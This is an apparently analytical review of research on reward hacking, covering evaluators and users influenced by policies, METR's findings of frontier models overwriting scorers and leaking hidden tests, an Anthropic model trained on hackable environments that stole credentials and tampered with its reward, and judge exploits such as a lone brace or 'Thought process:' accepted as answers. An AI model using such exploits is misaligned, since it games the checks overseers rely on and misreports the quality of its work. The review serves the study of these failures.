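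All these users were language models that the researchers did not retrain. They could react within a conversation but did not remember previous rounds or grow wary of a policy that had lied to them. Williams and colleagues explain that repeatedly deploying such policies to real people would have been very expensive and might have raised ethical problems. Their results show what training can find if some users react in these ways, but not how many real users do.

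### When the true reward depends on the policy

A known true reward can show that a user wrongly approved a failed booking, but it is less useful when the policy changes what the user wants. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this by giving a person several possible cognitive states, each with its own reward function, and letting the system's actions move the person between them.

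In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which turn him into a conspiracy theorist. At first, he rates seeing one at −100, but once he believes in them, he rates it at +100. Suppose doing nothing is always worth 0. The table gives the value of showing him conspiracy theories three times in a row.

| Whose judgement counts | Value |
|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | −300 |
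| Bob as he is at each step | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 |
| Bob as he is at the end | 300 |

No policy is best by every version of Bob's judgement, a situation Carroll and colleagues call normative ambiguity. Most people would probably side with Bob as he was at the start. But the same numbers could also fit a man whom an assistant nags into exercising, who hates it at first and is later glad of it. The experimenter therefore can't determine the true reward from the numbers alone.

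Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of choosing which of a person's changing wishes a system should optimize for, and found problems with all of them. Using the person's initial wishes can lock those wishes in. If someone already believes in conspiracy theories when training starts, the best policy by this standard keeps them believing, and retraining the reward model may not help because they will ask for more of the same. If the system uses the person's final wishes instead, nothing stops it from changing them. The researchers consider standard reinforcement learning from human feedback closest to this second approach, since raters judge a response after reading it.

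A more cautious rule allows a policy only if every possible version of the person prefers it to the system doing nothing. In Bob's case, the only policy that passes is to do nothing.

Limiting how far ahead the system plans doesn't reliably solve the problem either. If Bob's judgement at each step sets the reward for that step, influencing him increases the total reward only from the third step, so a system that looks two steps ahead has no incentive to do it. But a short-sighted system will show clickbait that a system planning further ahead would avoid, because the resulting loss of trust comes later.

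### A month with real users

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) measured a shift in real people's preferences. The researchers assigned about 980 participants to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations with an AI system over 28 days. Overall, the share who said they would prefer to talk to AI about personal issues rose from 25.4% beforehand to 31.9% afterward.

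| Assigned conversations | Preferred AI before | Preferred AI after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% | 34.4% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% |

The groups differed at the start, but their final preferences still differed after the researchers adjusted for this. Using AI for a month was not enough on its own to change people's preferences, since those of the non-personal group hardly changed.

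This is good evidence that conversations can change what users later choose, and therefore what a reward model trained on those choices would learn. It is not evidence of reward hacking, because the study compared topics of conversation rather than policies with different amounts of training, and participants may have discovered that the system helped them. It is hard to decide whether the change was an improvement, for the same reason as in Bob's case.

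### Is a frozen proxy the harsher test?

Campbell's law and the cobra effect describe a regulator and an agent who respond to each other. In the usual telling of the cobra story, people bred cobras to collect a bounty, the authorities noticed and cancelled it, and the breeders then released their snakes. An experiment with a permanent bounty would have shown the breeding but not the release.

A frozen proxy is arguably the harsher test of a safeguard. Nobody repairs the proxy, so the policy can exploit each flaw indefinitely, and a safeguard that works under these conditions should also work in real training. Wolf and colleagues' results partly support this argument, because the collapse at high divergence occurred with the first reward model and mostly disappeared with later ones.

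Changing raters or reward models in response to the policy can make errors worse, although the reply assumes it can only remove them. In the paragraph example, a reward model trained on a range of short and long answers and then frozen could learn that very long ones are bad, if it were allowed to penalise length. A model retrained only on the latest answers cannot learn this. Repairs can also favour exploits that are harder to see, as the filter did in the booking environment. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* warns that an evaluator and a policy that adapt to each other may settle on a concealed form of reward hacking.

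Repairing the evaluator may not undo what the policy has learned. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to exploit a frozen reward model while a second system learned to detect the exploits. A policy trained to game coding tasks also became more sycophantic, although nothing had directly rewarded it for sycophancy. A developer who then fixed the coding reward might still have a sycophantic model.

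Most importantly, a policy cannot change a frozen evaluator's standards. Training against a frozen proxy rigorously tests for flaws that exist when training begins, but it can't reveal flaws that arise because the evaluator responds to the policy.

The four Goodhart categories only partly fit these dynamics. Errors that retraining repairs are mostly extremal, and changing a rater's judgement is causal. But the formulas for all four mechanisms compare the proxy with a fixed goal, so when the policy changes the goal itself, none of them applies until someone chooses which goal to use.

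### Building an evaluator that responds

To study an evaluator that responds to the policy, an experimenter has to either change the evaluator by a known rule or let human raters change on their own, and keep a separate reference fixed. A control run with a frozen evaluator should receive the same number of labels. Otherwise, an improvement could come from extra labels rather than from the evaluator's response to the policy.

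The experimenter should also save every version of the policy and have both old and new evaluators score each one.

| | New raters | Raters with a month's experience |
|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 6.0 | 7.0 |
| Trained policy | 6.5 | 8.0 |

Someone who followed one group of raters through training would see the score rise from 6 to 8, but raters who had never used either policy would score the trained policy only half a point above the original. The experienced raters also score the original policy a full point higher, so much of the rise comes from a change in the raters. Wen and colleagues could not show such a change, because their raters judged old and new outputs without following a policy through training.

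If people's wishes can change too, the experimenter needs to record them before the experiment and include a comparison group that the policy does not try to influence. Carroll and colleagues define influence as a change from how the person's wishes would have developed if the system had done nothing. *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026) recommends following up with users days or weeks later and testing whether repeated use increases regret, entrenches beliefs or deepens reliance. If there is no single true reward, the experimenter can report results measured against both the initial and the final wishes.

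Experiments are harder to reproduce when the evaluator changes with the policy. Anyone can download a frozen reward model and check a published score, but a changing evaluator depends on every policy it has evaluated, so two labs running the same code with different random seeds may end up with different evaluators. In Wolf and colleagues' experiments, the same procedure rescued some overoptimised runs but not others.

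Repeating the runs takes a lot of computing time. In one study with a small policy and simulated labels, four rounds took about 35 hours on one graphics processor for each seed, plus 18 hours of scoring by the gold model. Eight seeds of a single variant would therefore take about 424 hours. Experiments with real users take more resources, and the experimenter cannot return those users to their original preferences for a second run. Simulated users can start afresh each time, but the experimenter has decided in advance how they can be influenced.

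## Do these experiments underrepresent the errors of real training?

Anyone who plants a flaw in a testbed or scripts a simulated user decides in advance what the policy can exploit. In real training nobody chooses the flaws, and the policy exploits whatever weaknesses the evaluator happens to have. This difference leads to a general criticism of testbeds with a known true reward, which has three premises:

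1. In current frontier training, the errors that matter most are flaws in reward models, raters and checkers that the policy finds and exploits.
2. Testbeds with a known true reward contain few such errors.
3. Results obtained with one kind of error need not hold for another.

Even if all three premises are true, they show only that results from the testbeds may fail to carry over to real training, not that the testbeds mislead researchers about the errors that matter, as the argument concludes. Some results may carry over, so each finding needs its own check.

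### Cheating in evaluations

Much of the public evidence for the first premise comes from tests of finished models. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, describes how OpenAI's o3 behaved on software and research tasks. In one task, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics processor. Its program looked up the correct answer, which the scoring software had already calculated, and disabled the step the scorer needed to measure the real running time. In another task, o3 replaced the evaluation function with one that always reported a perfect score.

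METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of o3's runs on one suite of tasks. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, it was more than 43 times as common, or about 30%. This may be because o3 could read the whole scoring function in RE-Bench, but those tasks may also have been harder, and the software around the model was different. The true rates may be considerably higher, since each of METR's two detection methods missed cases that the other caught.

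The model receives no reward in these evaluations. METR treats the cheating as evidence that o3 learned to cheat in training, which assumes that METR's tasks resemble the training environments. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, cites a comparison that gives this inference some support. DeepSeek-V3 had an exploit rate of 0.6%, while R1-Zero, a version with further reinforcement learning, had a rate of 13.9%. The survey calls this suggestive evidence about one model family.

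A year later, cheating made one of METR's main measurements almost unusable. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. METR (2026) calculated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon (hours) | 95% interval (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 | 5 to 40 |
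| Discard them | 71 | 13 to 11,400 |
| Count them as successes | over 270 | – |

METR considers none of these figures robust. In one case, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the contents of a hidden test suite. METR's definition of cheating covers both exploiting bugs in the environment and using forbidden strategies. A forbidden strategy that still earns a high score points to a scope error, because the scorer does not check whether the model followed the rules. In August 2026, METR reported that OpenAI agents that attacked another company's systems during an evaluation seemed to focus mainly on how the scorer worked.

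### Evidence from training runs

Qi, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) tested the link to training more directly in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*. They trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 production environments they knew to be hackable. They consider this a plausible proxy for an ordinary training run whose developer made little effort to prevent reward hacking.

The model learned to hack those environments and also behaved worse elsewhere. In simulated security tests, it stole credentials and attacked outside infrastructure to get an answer key, which it never did before this training. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward. When a test had no obvious grader, or offered no reward for misbehaving, the model appeared aligned. Because the researchers chose the environments for their flaws, the experiment shows how much damage such flaws can do but not how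 common they are.

Other reports describe exploits that developers noticed during training. *Gaia2* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for AI agents, describes an agent trained with the benchmark's verifier as its reward. The agent learned to put increasingly complex code into its tool calls, which overwhelmed the language model acting as judge and made it accept failed runs. Adding a style check solved the problem. Wang and colleagues cite several reports of policies that exploited judges in rubric-based training through length, self-praise or flattery. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 is a case involving user ratings.

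Reward hacking can become less common from one model to the next. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares GPT-5.6 Sol with its successor, Astra, on 54,218 simulated coding tasks. A monitor flagged misbehaviour at the two lower severity levels in 19.5% of tasks for Sol and 13.6% for Astra, and reward hacking was among the categories that fell. In a separate test, the hardest security problems included a planted shortcut that the models were not authorised to use. With maximum reasoning effort, Sol mounted a substantial attack on the shortcut in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none.

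The drop in flags may overstate the improvement, because the monitor judged the models' chains of thought (the reasoning they write before answering), and Astra's chains of thought reveal less. On impossible coding tasks, Astra often described its workaround as ordinary restructuring of the code, while Sol more openly described its own as a way around the constraint. OpenAI also reports that reasoning about grading, rewards or monitoring increased slightly during Astra's training. A model that looks for flaws in its evaluator would probably reason this way, though such reasoning is not itself reward hacking.

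### Does any kind of error dominate?

This evidence shows that frontier models find and exploit flaws in their evaluators and that such flaws can do serious damage, but not that these errors matter more than others. *EvalSafetyGap* distinguishes four mechanisms of reward hacking: exploiting a learned reward, exploiting tests or visible cases, manipulating the execution environment, and neglecting qualities that nobody measures. No one seems to have published measurements of how much each contributes in frontier training, so any claim that one dominates lacks data to support it.

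The answer would also depend on whether one counted the errors or measured the damage they do. Suppose a developer has 100 environments. In 40 of them, incomplete tests each reduce the true reward by 1%, and in two others the model can overwrite the scorer, which reduces it by 90% each time. Incomplete tests are 20 times as common, but the overwritable scorers do 4.5 times as much damage in total.

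Another objection to the first premise is that much current training uses programs as evaluators. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, survey 58 studies of errors in automatically computed rewards, mostly from programs or models that check an answer against a reference, and say that training with such rewards now underpins most open reasoning models. Using programs as evaluators brings back the scope errors of handwritten reward functions. For example, *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) warns that a checker may run only the visible tests, or accept printed output as evidence that a program is correct. The older testbeds are therefore more relevant to current training than the criticism implies.

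The policy also cannot exploit many checker errors. In one audit that Gupta and Joshi describe, 38.5% of 226,000 answers that a checker had rejected were correct. The checker had often rejected them because of differences in language or notation. Rejecting correct answers slows learning and can lower final accuracy, but it does not reward wrong answers.

Most of the exploits that do occur are adversarial only in the broad sense. A habit of seeking high scores, learned in training, is enough to explain why o3 replaced the evaluation function. The Anthropic model comes closer to the strict sense, because its chain of thought expressed a strong desire to satisfy the grader, and it pursued that goal in situations unlike its training. But its apparent goal was the score itself, not some further purpose. Qi and colleagues found no evidence of self-preservation or of attempts to gain reward beyond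 the current episode.

Gao and colleagues left out adversarial effects because their models were too weak. That reason no longer applies, since o3 actively manipulated its proxy when it replaced the evaluation function.

### The testbeds of 2022 and those of 2026

The second premise describes the early testbeds fairly well. Pan and colleagues chose the errors in their formulas, and Gao and colleagues' policies could not alter the reward model and could learn how it worked only through its scores. But some Riverraid agents still found a simulator bug that nobody had planted.

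The criticism that these experiments underrepresent the errors of real training applies less well to recent ones. Gupta and Joshi tabulate 16 studies of how errors in the reward affect training, and in eight of them the policy learned to exploit the error. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) starts with an exact true reward for every output and degrades it in ways that imitate common practice, such as checking only the outcome or having a language model decide. In every repetition, training on one of these degraded versions led to a lower true reward than training on the exact reward.

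*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) used seven existing judges with their natural flaws. Some accept a lone opening brace, or the words "Thought process:", as a correct answer to a math problem. The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy with GRPO on a judge's verdicts and kept a separate, rule-based checker as the true reward.

They predicted which flaw the policy would exploit first by calculating each flaw's exposure, the number of rewards it should earn per training step at the start:

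exposure = 256 answers per step × how often the policy produces the pattern × how often the judge accepts it.

Two invented flaws show why both rates matter.

| Flaw | Policy produces it | Judge accepts it | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1% of the time | 90% of the time | 0.23 |
| B | 2% of the time | 40% of the time | 2.05 |

A fools the judge more easily, but the policy should exploit B first because it earns rewards from B about nine times as fast. The policy exploited a flaw in 12 of the 36 main runs. The flaw it exploited first had the highest exposure in all 12, but the judge accepted that flaw most often in only six.

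The judges' flaws in this testbed were real, but the policy's habit of producing the 14 patterns was still planted. Before fine-tuning, the policy produced any of them in only 19 of 174,760 answers, and in control runs without planted examples it exploited nothing within 300 steps. Lyu and colleagues therefore fine-tuned it on examples of the patterns.

The bigger gap is in scale and type of task. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model, few train a model with more than 32 billion parameters, and most use mathematics tasks. They found audits of the checkers for agents that work through long tasks with tools, but no studies that train such agents. The run on 80 production environments comes closest to filling this gap, but it is too recent for other researchers to have built on it.

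### The same error rate, different outcomes

The third premise has the most support. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the harm an error does depends less on how often it occurs than on whether the policy can find and reproduce it. In one experiment they describe, researchers flipped the rewards on 40% of questions, and a model still reached 72% on a mathematics test, compared with 76% when the rewards were correct. In another, the checker accepted wrong answers that contained the trigger "python", and accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%.

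For random errors, a simple formula predicts the effect on the speed of learning:

J = 1 − share of wrong answers accepted − share of right answers rejected.

A checker that accepts a random 1% of wrong answers and makes no other mistakes has a J of 0.99, so learning should be about 1% slower. If the 1% instead consists of all the wrong answers that contain a certain phrase, J starts at the same value but falls to zero once the policy learns to always include the phrase, because the checker then accepts every wrong answer. An experiment with random errors would not show this failure.

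A judge with higher overall accuracy can also be exploited more often. Lyu and colleagues compared a judge that was 97.9% accurate on a fixed set with one that was 93.3% accurate. On hard problems, policies exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the less accurate judge in only one. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, different ways of degrading one exact reward led to four distinct patterns of behaviour in training.

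Some results hold across different errors. For example, difficult tasks seem to encourage reward hacking in several settings. Lyu and colleagues saw exploitation in 12 of 21 runs on hard problems with planted examples, and in none on easy problems. Roth and colleagues found that agents opened the planted solution and test files more often on harder terminal tasks. Half of the first offences came in the first quarter of the run.

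The causes may differ, though. If an exploit is the only accepted answer in a GRPO group of eight, its reward is about 2.5 standard deviations above the group's average, compared with about 0.5 if five honest answers are also accepted. GRPO therefore reinforces an exploit more strongly on hard problems. This can't explain how Roth and colleagues' agents behaved during the test, since those agents were not learning from it.

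### Sharp transitions

Pan and colleagues saw true reward fall abruptly with larger networks, and these falls were mostly extremal failures. Strategic exploitation should not make abrupt falls rarer, because an exploit with several steps may earn nothing until the policy can complete all of them, and training then reinforces it quickly. Gupta and Joshi describe a policy that tried and failed to overwrite its evaluator, went back to honest attempts, and later succeeded in overwriting it, after which nearly all its answers were hacks.

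The lack of warning from smaller networks may not carry over to real training. Lyu and colleagues could often predict when exploitation would begin during training, because the step at which it began was roughly inversely proportional to exposure. They recorded their predictions before ten further runs. In nine of them, they correctly named the first flaw the policy would exploit, and exploitation began within the predicted window.

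These predictions cover only the first exploit. In several runs, the policy later switched to another flaw that the judge accepted more often. The predictions also require a list of candidate flaws, and nobody can calculate the exposure of a flaw that is not on the list. For frontier models, which can invent new exploits, an abrupt change could still come without warning.

### Smooth scaling laws

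Gao and colleagues' curves come from regressional and extremal errors in reward models trained on a limited number of labels. As they warned, the scaling laws fitted to these curves would probably fail if the policy exploited the reward model strategically.

The laws predict true reward from the distance d = √KL. Suppose a policy originally produces a lone brace once in 10,000 answers and then learns to produce nothing else. Its KL divergence is ln 10,000 ≈ 9.2, so d is about 3. With the invented coefficients used earlier for reinforcement learning, the laws predict that true reward is still rising at that distance and peaks at 7.4, even though the policy no longer answers any questions. The distance measures how much the policy has changed, but not whether the change came from many small improvements or from one trick.

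Averages across runs also become less informative. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which five of ten otherwise identical runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers. If the collapsed runs scored 0% and the others 80%, the average would be 40%, which no run scored. A smooth curve through such averages would reflect how often runs collapse more than how good any policy is.

Other quantities may still show regularities. For example, a simple law relates exposure to the start of exploitation, though the evidence for it comes from one small policy and 14 patterns.

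### The value of extra labels

In experiments by Gao and colleagues and by Aouad and colleagues, extra labels reduced regressional and extremal errors and made reward models safer to optimise. But more labels do not help if the policy can fool whoever supplies them.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) makes this argument formally. Even a training record that contains every prompt, answer and verdict, plus the policy's parameters and gradients, is consistent with more than one account of which accepted answers are correct. No monitor can therefore identify the hacks from that record alone. For example, if a checker accepts 70 of 100 answers, the record looks the same whether 70 or only 40 are correct.

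Labels from an independent source help, but the policy may need many of them. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a perfect checker sometimes replaced an exploitable one. Using the perfect checker on every tenth step slowed the damage in milder cases, but preventing collapse required a correct reward on every second step. Even then, the policy kept producing the trigger. In another study, correct labels for 20% of problems prevented collapse when the researchers chose the problems carefully, but not when they chose them at random.

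Improving the evaluator has similar limits. According to Gupta and Joshi, retraining judges on known exploits reduced the average number of wrongly accepted answers per run from 655 to 42, but a new search found strings that the retrained judges wrongly accepted 9 to 31% of the time. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, the reference panel still rejected 15 to 28% of the criteria for which policies newly gained credit from the stronger of the two judges. That share did not grow during training, so the stronger judge limited exploitation without ending it.

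The relationship between the number of labels and the benefit is therefore unlikely to carry over to real training. The more general finding, that labels should cover the policy's current behaviour, probably will carry over, provided the labels come from someone the policy cannot fool in the same way.

### What remains of the criticism

The criticism is too strong as a claim about all testbeds, because recent ones contain errors that policies find and exploit, and nobody has shown that such errors outweigh other errors in frontier training. It is most defensible as the narrower claim that few experiments with a known true reward train a large model on long tasks with tools, against an evaluator whose flaws nobody planted. Developers should therefore not use the existing curves, size thresholds or label counts to predict how much true reward such training would lose.

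A developer could test even this narrower claim by repeating a run like Anthropic's, which trained a large model on production environments with known flaws. The developer would score every saved version of the model with an independent check not used in training, then sort the lost reward by type of flaw. This would produce both the missing curve and the missing count.
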